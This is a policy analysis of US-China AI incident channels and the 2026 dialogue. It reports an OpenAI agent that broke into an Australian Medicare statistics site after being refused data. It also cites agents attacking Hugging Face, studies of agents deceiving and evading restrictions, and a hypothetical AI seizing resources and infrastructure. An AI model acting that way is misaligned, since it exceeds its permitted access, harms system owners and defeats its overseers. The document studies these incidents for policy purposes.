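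Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate 12 topics for feasibility and value. Some of the topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues' study. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

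The sample is tiny, and Kimmel recruited mostly from personal contacts. Still, the people who had negotiated with Chinese officials were more pessimistic than the rest, and their experience is closer to what a new channel would face. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the topics that ranked highest were nuclear risk, AI help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and dangers from non-state groups.

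### Six designs

Three weeks after the Geneva meeting, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed an emergency line. More detailed plans followed when Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) described a system of routine notices. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposed standing talks with military and civilian branches. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) called for government experts to exchange testing methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already examined joint research.

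| Design | Who would take part | What they would exchange | When they would use it | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency line | Leaders or military commanders | Word that an event is unintended, and requests for help | During a dangerous malfunction | Ruhl |
| Incident notices | State Department and CAISI; Foreign Ministry and Cyberspace Administration | Technical facts about incidents | After a serious incident, with routine contact in between | Elmgren and Koh |
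| Exchange of testing methods | Experts from government agencies | Ways to test models and reduce their risks | At regular meetings | MacCarthy and Schonander |
| Military working group | Defence officials and technical staff | Definitions, notification procedures and reviews of incidents | At regular meetings and after incidents | Godek and Elmgren |
| Company contacts | AI developers | Safety practices and signs of misuse | Regularly, or when a company detects an attack | Siddiqui and colleagues, and in part IDAIS |
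| Joint research | Universities, institutes and companies | Verification methods and shared safety procedures | During agreed projects | Bucknall and colleagues |

The designs can overlap. Godek and Elmgren's standing talks, for example, would also agree procedures for incident notices and include industry representatives.

### Emergency lines that nobody answered

Ruhl gives two examples of when an emergency line might help. In one, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military has to convince China that whatever the weapon does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system in a third country is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments have only minutes to respond together.

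Ruhl's main model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow diplomatic messages were. Soviet diplomats in Washington had depended on a messenger to carry their telegrams to the Western Union office. Leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1971 the two governments agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and certain planned missile launches.

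Ruhl suggested that an AI version of the 1971 agreement could require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. Ruhl compared such notices to the reports that American companies had to make to their own government in 2024 under Biden's executive order. Trump has since revoked that order, which makes notice harder to give because Washington no longer receives those reports.

The United States and China already have two emergency lines, one set up for leaders in 1998 and one for defence officials in 2008. Their record is poor. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the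 defence line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

The defence line reportedly worked better in 2020. American officials had learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, is said to have told his counterpart that none was coming. China wanted that information, whereas in 1999, 2001 and 2023 it was angry about something the United States had done and left the phone unanswered to show it. Anger doesn't always prevent communication, though, since the Soviet Union and the United States did talk over Afghanistan. Public evidence may make the lines look worse than they are, because officials complain about unanswered calls while records of successful ones tend to stay classified.

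A new line would need to be faster too. Elmgren and Koh report that the defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call. UK AISI estimates that a human expert could take over its simulated company network in about 20 hours, so an attack could be finished long before the two sides spoke. The officers who answered also might not know enough about AI to judge what they were hearing.

### Notices, standing talks and the military

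Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, try to avoid these failures by making contact routine. In their design, officials would exchange technical information even when nothing was wrong, so they would know each other and have an agreed form for reporting an incident. An incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers lives or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Gradual problems would not count. Notices would be voluntary and carry no further obligation.

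The State Department would host the American end, and CAISI would supply the technical knowledge. The State Department has relevant experience because it houses the American side of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which handles arms control notices. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead so that messages reach experts directly.

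Elmgren and Koh exclude clearly hostile incidents that one government attributes to the other, which should stop the channel from filling with accusations. But in the first hours of a cyberattack, officials may not know whether a criminal, a runaway AI agent or a foreign intelligence service is responsible. Waiting until they are sure may make the notice too late to help, while sending it immediately may mean asking the attacker for advice. A sensible rule would let either side send basic facts before anyone has attributed the attack.

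They also prefer civilian hosts because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political disputes. Civilian hosting offers only partial protection, however. Kimmel notes that after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change as well as military talks.

Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. The precedent has a mixed record, since China cancelled the maritime meetings, among others, over Pelosi's visit, though they later resumed. Under the plan, the two governments would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its military branch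 would use existing defence channels to deal with AI in physical systems, such as drones.

The US National Security Commission on AI had earlier suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. According to Ruhl, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry. With such rules, commanders could know before an incident how to behave around the other side's unmanned vessels, so the rules would still help if one side didn't answer calls during a crisis. Rules agreed in advance are more valuable for military AI because that is where a misunderstanding could most quickly lead to shooting and where China has been quickest to break off contact.

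### Exchanging methods instead of promises

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, want the United States and China to explain to each other how they test models for dangerous abilities, then use whatever they find helpful from the other's methods. The talks would begin with three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander reject the idea that the talks should be a negotiation, and neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

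Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines for actions such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments need to build more trust before attempting either.

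A 2015 agreement on cyber espionage supports their caution. Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A government that traced a theft to the other country would still have had to show who ordered it and why. A promise not to help criminals misuse AI could run into the same problem, whereas exchanging testing methods requires no enforcement.

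But it requires suitable people on both sides. The Asia Society notes that CAISI's nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, tests no models itself, although several of its members do. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is active in Chinese AI safety, is on an American trade blacklist. The Asia Society hopes that talks will push China to concentrate testing in a few institutions with more authority. It also finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers.

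The most useful methods may also be the hardest to share. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for dangerous abilities often depend on techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and some developers later built it into their products. Tests of hacking ability can also reveal what a government knows about weaknesses in its own infrastructure. Under the American executive order of June 2026, the benchmark for advanced hacking ability is classified, so CAISI could not simply share it with a Chinese institute. Exchanges about reliability, or about whether test questions have leaked into training data, would be easier but would do less to reduce the most serious risks.

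### Contacts between companies

Companies know their own models better than any government does, and they see attacks first. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend contacts between companies, among other dialogues. The London signatories wanted governments and industry to share technical signs of AI-enabled attacks, so that a developer that spotted a hacking group could warn others before the group moved to their models. A Chinese developer could not cut off an attacker using an open-weight model, but it might help identify which model the attacker was using and what that model could do.

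The companies also have reasons to limit contact, including the dispute over distillation. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Commercial contacts can also spread capabilities unintentionally. Bucknall and colleagues describe Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998 under Kai-Fu Lee. Lee later founded a Chinese AI company, and in 2015 the laboratory's researchers introduced a new neural network design that greatly advanced the field.

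Government involvement could make contacts safer for the companies, since an official programme could include rules on what they may disclose. But Chinese developers would be warier of admitting weaknesses to a government that can blacklist them.

### What rivals can research together

American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. Bucknall and colleagues asked which safety research governments could support without harming their own security. They considered whether joint work would make AI in general more capable, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do damage.

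| Area of research | Main danger of working with a rival |
|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about models and chips | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols, or shared safety procedures and definitions | A country shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | A partner uses it to build more capable models, or tampers with it |
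| Evaluation, or testing what models can do | Test methods improve the rival's models or reveal secrets |

They judge verification and protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does little to make a model more capable, and a common definition of an AI incident uses knowledge that both sides already have. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses, to guard against hidden flaws. They assess the risks of cooperation but not the benefits, so an area they rate as safe may still offer little benefit.

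Two Cold War precedents are somewhat encouraging. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited if neither had an accidental explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Later, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested methods for measuring nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms control agreements.

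Some AI safety methods also make models more useful, whereas a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which can make it both safer and better at following instructions. An American official might reasonably refuse to share an improved version of that method with a Chinese developer.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data is closer to the nuclear lock, because it removes an ability from the model. The London signatories called it one of the few precautions that might work for open-weight models and wanted developers to publish working versions. Moonshot tried something similar with hacking material, with limited success, before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Sharing a better filter would not help a rival get ahead, although a detailed list of what to remove could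 also guide someone looking for that material. Filters that block users' questions about nuclear weapons are another candidate. The Asia Society says that Anthropic and the US Department of Energy's nuclear agency have developed some together and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry group.

### What Washington would learn, and what it would give away

In July 2026 former American officials offered a more self-interested reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that dialogue was how Washington learned where Chinese AI was going and what its "successes and failures" were. Chu argued that without talks the United States would not be able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chow (2026) reported the remarks, made at an Asia Society event, in *Renewed US-China AI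 dialogue serves US security interests*.

The obvious objection is that China would learn from the talks too. Chinese officials could infer what worried Washington from the Americans' questions, and would learn how American companies tested and controlled their models from the answers. Tong Zhao thought in 2024 that Beijing wanted talks partly for such insight. The exchange might even favour China, because American agencies can already download and test most leading Chinese models, while China can't do the same with closed American ones. But Washington could learn things from talks that no test would show, such as which Chinese official has the power to stop a release.

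Stating Chu's reasoning in public also weakens it, because Chinese officials who expect Americans to look for weaknesses to exploit will be tempted to send people who know little and to say less. Elmgren and Koh's design limits what each side can learn by restricting notices to technical facts about incidents and excluding intelligence exchanges. Washington would learn less about Chinese AI than Chu hopes, but Beijing would have less reason to leave the next call unanswered.

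## May to December 2026: three summits and an agreed incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments resumed the official AI talks that had lapsed after Geneva. By late September they had agreed on a regular dialogue, a further exchange in November and an incident channel. Each government described the agreement in only about 45 words, and most of the practical details remain unknown.

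### Beijing in May

Trump went to Beijing in mid-May, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The Chinese side announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a new dialogue on AI, as Geopolitechs reported. The White House's own list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not include AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, and announces a new Board of Trade and a new Board of Investment to manage economic relations.

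Washington may have thought the AI talks too minor or too awkward to list. Other parts of the US government were treating China as an adversary that spring. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The State Department had also sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces.

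China's Foreign Ministry treated the matter as settled between the presidents. On 25 July it said it was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, the news site China.com.cn reported.

### New York, 20 September

The AI talks took place within a trade negotiation. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence, after several on economics. Four days later, according to the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and the first dialogue on AI under that mechanism.

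Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After the meeting, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal channel that would include an emergency hotline, and would meet again in Shenzhen in November. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), he wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control.

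Diplomats and security officials had led the talks in Geneva. Economic officials led the 2026 talks. They already negotiated with each other regularly and reported to presidents with a strong interest in the outcome. That probably made agreement easier, since the officials in Geneva were a new group and could do little in one meeting.

It also has drawbacks. The US Treasury doesn't test AI models, so somebody else has to supply the technical knowledge. A trade negotiation is a natural place for China to ask for looser chip controls, a subject MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep out of any AI talks. If the two countries quarrel over tariffs, the same officials will have to handle both that dispute and the AI dialogue.

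### One agreement, two names

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks at the White House on the 24th. Late on the 25th, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its list of outcomes the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The news article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both documents.

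| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
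| Choice of term | Both presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The matching phrases suggest that officials negotiated a common text, as they apparently did for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The September passages on AI contain no complaints, unlike the Geneva summaries.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not superintelligence in the race theorists' sense. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term. But China's list uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials kept using it in the following weeks. Xi may have agreed only that the Americans could use their own term.

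The two names do little harm in general discussion. They could matter more in an emergency, because someone who took "SI incident" literally might think it excluded an accident with an ordinary AI agent. Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks produced parallel glossaries to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

AI is seventh of the eight items on China's list. China also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum could help in an accident involving an autonomous weapon, but China's list does not link it to AI.

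### What the governments did not publish

Neither text names the offices that will run the incident channel or the people who will answer it, and neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other.

If an American company discovered that its AI agents had broken into a Chinese bank and were still active there, an official in Washington could not tell from the September texts whether this counted as an incident, or whom to call in Beijing and how quickly. The texts also leave open what the official should reveal about the model and whether China could expect American help in stopping the agents. Elmgren and Koh's proposal had defined an incident and suggested which agencies should handle the notices.

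The governments may have settled some of this privately, but *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reports that Chinese participants in the negotiations said they had very little time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. The article is by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, so it is a fair guide to what Beijing was willing to have people discuss, though not an official position.

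The article begins with the need for officials to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. The article's third proposal is to put AI governance into a wider framework that gives more countries a say.

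The demand for consequences goes further than Elmgren and Koh's proposal for voluntary notices. It would in principle make the channel more dependable, but it could also make agreement harder. A government that risks a penalty for reporting late has a reason to argue that the event was never reportable, and no outside body could easily settle the dispute. Yuyuan Tantian argues more convincingly that notices build a record of cases, which both countries need in order to learn how such accidents develop.

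Much of that record would have to come from companies. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first while the federal government was slow. Many leading American developers are based in California, so a state reporting rule for them would give the federal government more information to pass on, though the state could not run a diplomatic hotline itself.

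### Guardrails and human control

Trump and Xi jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity for the first time at the White House on 24 September, but they described the problem very differently. Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted it "always under human control", The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

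The two positions were closer than this contrast suggests. Xi proposed no limit on what a developer may build or release, and almost any government could accept the principle of "human control". Trump rejected limits but accepted the incident channel, which leaves American companies as free as before. The agreement therefore resembles the one at Lima, which required neither side to give up anything in the race. Both would have found it much harder to agree on pacing.

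The two governments then took almost opposite positions on global AI governance. Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments can still talk despite this disagreement, but Washington will probably resist the wider participation that Yuyuan Tantian wanted.

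Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said that the presidents had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The common text does not include this point. At Geneva, misuse had been an American complaint about China. If Wang's summary is accurate, preventing it had become a shared task, although neither government said whose misuse it meant. Misuse by criminals would be easier to address together than misuse by either government's own hackers.

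### Bessent's agenda for November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

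The September texts do not include testing before release. Such testing is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander had proposed in July, and it would be particularly useful for open-weight models. But exchanging practices does not oblige anyone to use them, and Bessent did not suggest that either government would require Chinese or American developers to run the same tests.

The incident channel does not seem to have been working yet. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, and Phoenix News's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that the Americans hoped to build it with China and would make AI a priority at Shenzhen. More than six weeks had passed since the White House summit, which is a short time for rivals to set up a secure line but a long time compared with the speed of an AI-run cyberattack.

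Bessent also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. In the same speech, he discussed farm trade and tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. He said the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

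### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced its new limits on chips in overseas data centres used by Chinese companies, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. The presidents were nevertheless friendly in public. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

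The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, quotes him describing it in two ways. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

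China's account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and wants AI to remain under human control at all times. That general principle would cover military decisions, but Xi does not mention them, and his remark is not a Chinese commitment about the use of force.

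If Bessent is right, the understanding covers much more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons did. It is also less certain, because it rests on an American official's spoken summary and not on matching texts that each government could later quote to the other. Bessent's two versions also differ in what they allow. If a commander orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the second version allows the attack because a human was involved in launching it. The first version might not, because choosing a target is also a military decision.

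Even the stricter version requires only that a person be "involved". An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a list of 50 targets is involved, but is probably not exercising much judgment. The Lima agreement left the same gap for nuclear warning systems. To close it, the militaries would have to agree on how much time and information the person must have, which they may not want to reveal.

Bessent did not think the understanding conflicted with competition. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He also said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few.

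### The November exchange and the Miami meeting

It is unclear whether the exchange that both governments had promised for November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents evidently talked about AI there. Officials may have held a session alongside them, but neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions one. On 24 November the Chinese news organisation Caixin published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, with a photo caption that still described the exchange as set for November. If officials did meet, it is unclear who attended or whether they agreed on any of the details missing from the September texts.

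Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. Reuters expected them to discuss the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and listed no AI item. A wider AI agreement among the G20 members looks unlikely, because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI, Stan reports. Trump and Xi could still use the meeting to announce how the incident channel will work.

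### Did Chinese capability cause the talks?

Chinese models improved quickly in 2026, and the US and Chinese governments started talking. The order of events shows that the improvement did not simply cause the talks.

| 2026 | Advances in AI | Official talks |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview (American), DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) | |
| May | | Agreement in Beijing to hold AI talks |
| June | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | |
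| July | Kimi K3 (Chinese) | |
| August | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | |
| September | | New York talks, then agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | |
| November | | Shenzhen meeting |

Kimi K3 came out two months after the Beijing summit and GLM-5.3 three months after it, so neither could have caused the May agreement. The newest leading Chinese model at the time was DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI had just put about eight months behind the frontier, a reassuring result by the standards of 2026.

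The American advance fits the May date better. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about a month before Trump travelled, which gave Beijing a strong reason to want information about American AI. The model may also have made American officials think about China, since anyone who accepted the eight-month estimate in May would have expected a Chinese equivalent around December. Expected Chinese capability could therefore have influenced the May agreement. The dates do not show whether the concern was the American model, the Chinese models that would follow it, or both.

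By September the forecast had partly come true, and the governments agreed on something more specific than talks. This is the best evidence in the sequence that Chinese capability was a cause. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during the summer, and more people in the American industry were calling for AI development to be paced. The worry Bessent expressed in New York about agents escaping control fits the OpenAI incident at least as well as it fits any Chinese model.

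Bessent's other remarks do not settle the question. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Less than two weeks before the New York talks, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Both times he was talking about the lag and arguing for competing harder. In November he did talk about what Chinese models could do, but his remedy was again to stay ahead. Berkowitz nevertheless reads the September agreement as an acknowledgement that China is serious competition. That could be true even though Bessent did not say it, since a negotiator has little reason to tell a rival that its progress has forced him to talk.

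### Trade and friendship as rival explanations

The summits would probably have happened whatever Chinese developers released. Trump and Xi had planned to visit each other's countries when they agreed on a trade truce at Busan in October 2025, before any of the advances of 2026. Both then needed the truce to last, and in September they extended it by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. An agreement to talk about AI was easy to add to the tariff cuts and coal purchases.

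Chinese officials described the dialogue in much the same way. Guo called it integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", Beijing's phrase for the whole relationship. The use of trade negotiators in New York also fits this explanation.

However, diplomacy is not the whole explanation, because the presidents also had a truce and a friendly meeting at Busan in October, and they agreed on almost nothing about AI. The April jump in hacking ability may have put the subject on the agenda by May. The type of meeting could also have made a difference, because a state visit leaves more time for preparation than a meeting called to stop a trade war. The wish for something to announce is also a poor explanation of the May agreement, because the White House left it off its list.

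A longer comparison helps a little:

| Period | Chinese models | Relations between the presidents | Official AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to November 2024 | Years behind, as many Americans believed | Summits at Woodside and Lima | Geneva meeting and nuclear statement |
| 2025 | Months behind, after DeepSeek's R1 | Trade war, then a truce in October | None |
| May to November 2026 | Months behind, and capable of some network attacks by July | Three summits | New York talks, a dialogue and an agreed incident channel |

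Official AI talks followed summits more closely than they followed Chinese progress. Washington sought talks in 2023, when it thought China was far behind, but no talks followed in 2025 after R1 shocked Washington that January. A narrow gap was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for talks. But these are only three periods, and both the diplomacy and the models' capabilities changed between 2025 and 2026, so this record can't show what would have happened if the presidents had been just as friendly and Chinese models had stopped improving.

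Diplomacy probably best explains the timing of the talks, while the capability of AI models better explains their subject. Ruhl proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, but neither government adopted the idea until agents had attacked real companies and models had taken over simulated networks. The first examples were American systems, and Chinese systems made it harder for Washington to believe that it could deal with the danger by controlling its own companies.

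Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the new working-level contacts looked like an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. The trade truce will soon test whether that has worked. If the truce collapses and officials keep the AI dialogue going, they must see some value in it apart from the friendship between Trump and Xi. If China suspends the dialogue, as it suspended climate and military talks with the United States in 2022 in a dispute over Taiwan, the dialogue probably depended on the summits.

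## Which risks a US-China channel could reduce

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, but they did not publish a list of the dangers it should cover. Some dangers suit such a channel much better than others. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Do both governments lose if it happens?
- Can one government warn the other without revealing secrets?
- Can the recipient check the warning?
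- Can the recipient act in time?

A government that benefits from an incident has little reason to report it. A sender may leave out the important part of a report to protect a valuable secret, and the recipient may not believe a report that nobody can check. Even a true and detailed report is of little use if it arrives after the damage is done.

### An American agent in an Australian health portal

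AI agents have already caused trouble across borders. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

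The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
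| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it searched its past agent runs after the July attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before telling the Australians, and later said it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours after it arrived.

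If the law had required OpenAI to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the email would have gone out around 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A contact point staffed around the clock could have removed most of the last nine days. Together the two changes would have saved at most 35 of the 92 days, because OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach during the first 54. To shorten that period, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents while they were running.

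The agent had stopped long before August, so an earlier notice would not have prevented anything it did. But it would have let Services Australia fix the flaw sooner, before someone malicious could find it.

A duty to notify also needs a low threshold. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare breach would probably not have met that definition, although a regulator would want to know about it. One solution is to use urgent calls for emergencies and brief written notices for any unauthorised access to a foreign government's systems.

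If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI would probably have told officials in Washington, who would then have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. American intelligence agencies might have preferred to keep quiet about a security flaw in a Chinese government server. Meanwhile, a Chinese investigator who found the test file could reasonably have taken it for the work of American spies.

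This kind of accident still suits a channel well. Neither government gains from it, except perhaps by learning of the security hole. A notice can give just the server, the time and the file name, which reveal almost nothing about the model, and the recipient can check them against its own records. If the agent is still active, its developer can switch it off, so the victim needs a way to ask for that.

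For now, the notices would mostly go from Washington to Beijing. In September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. But it found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A promise to report such accidents would therefore burden American companies more than Chinese ones at first. It may also be one of the few terms in an AI agreement that would appeal to Beijing.

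In the week of the White House summit, two weeks after writing to a public inbox in Canberra, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI also offered in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

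### Criminals with AI tools

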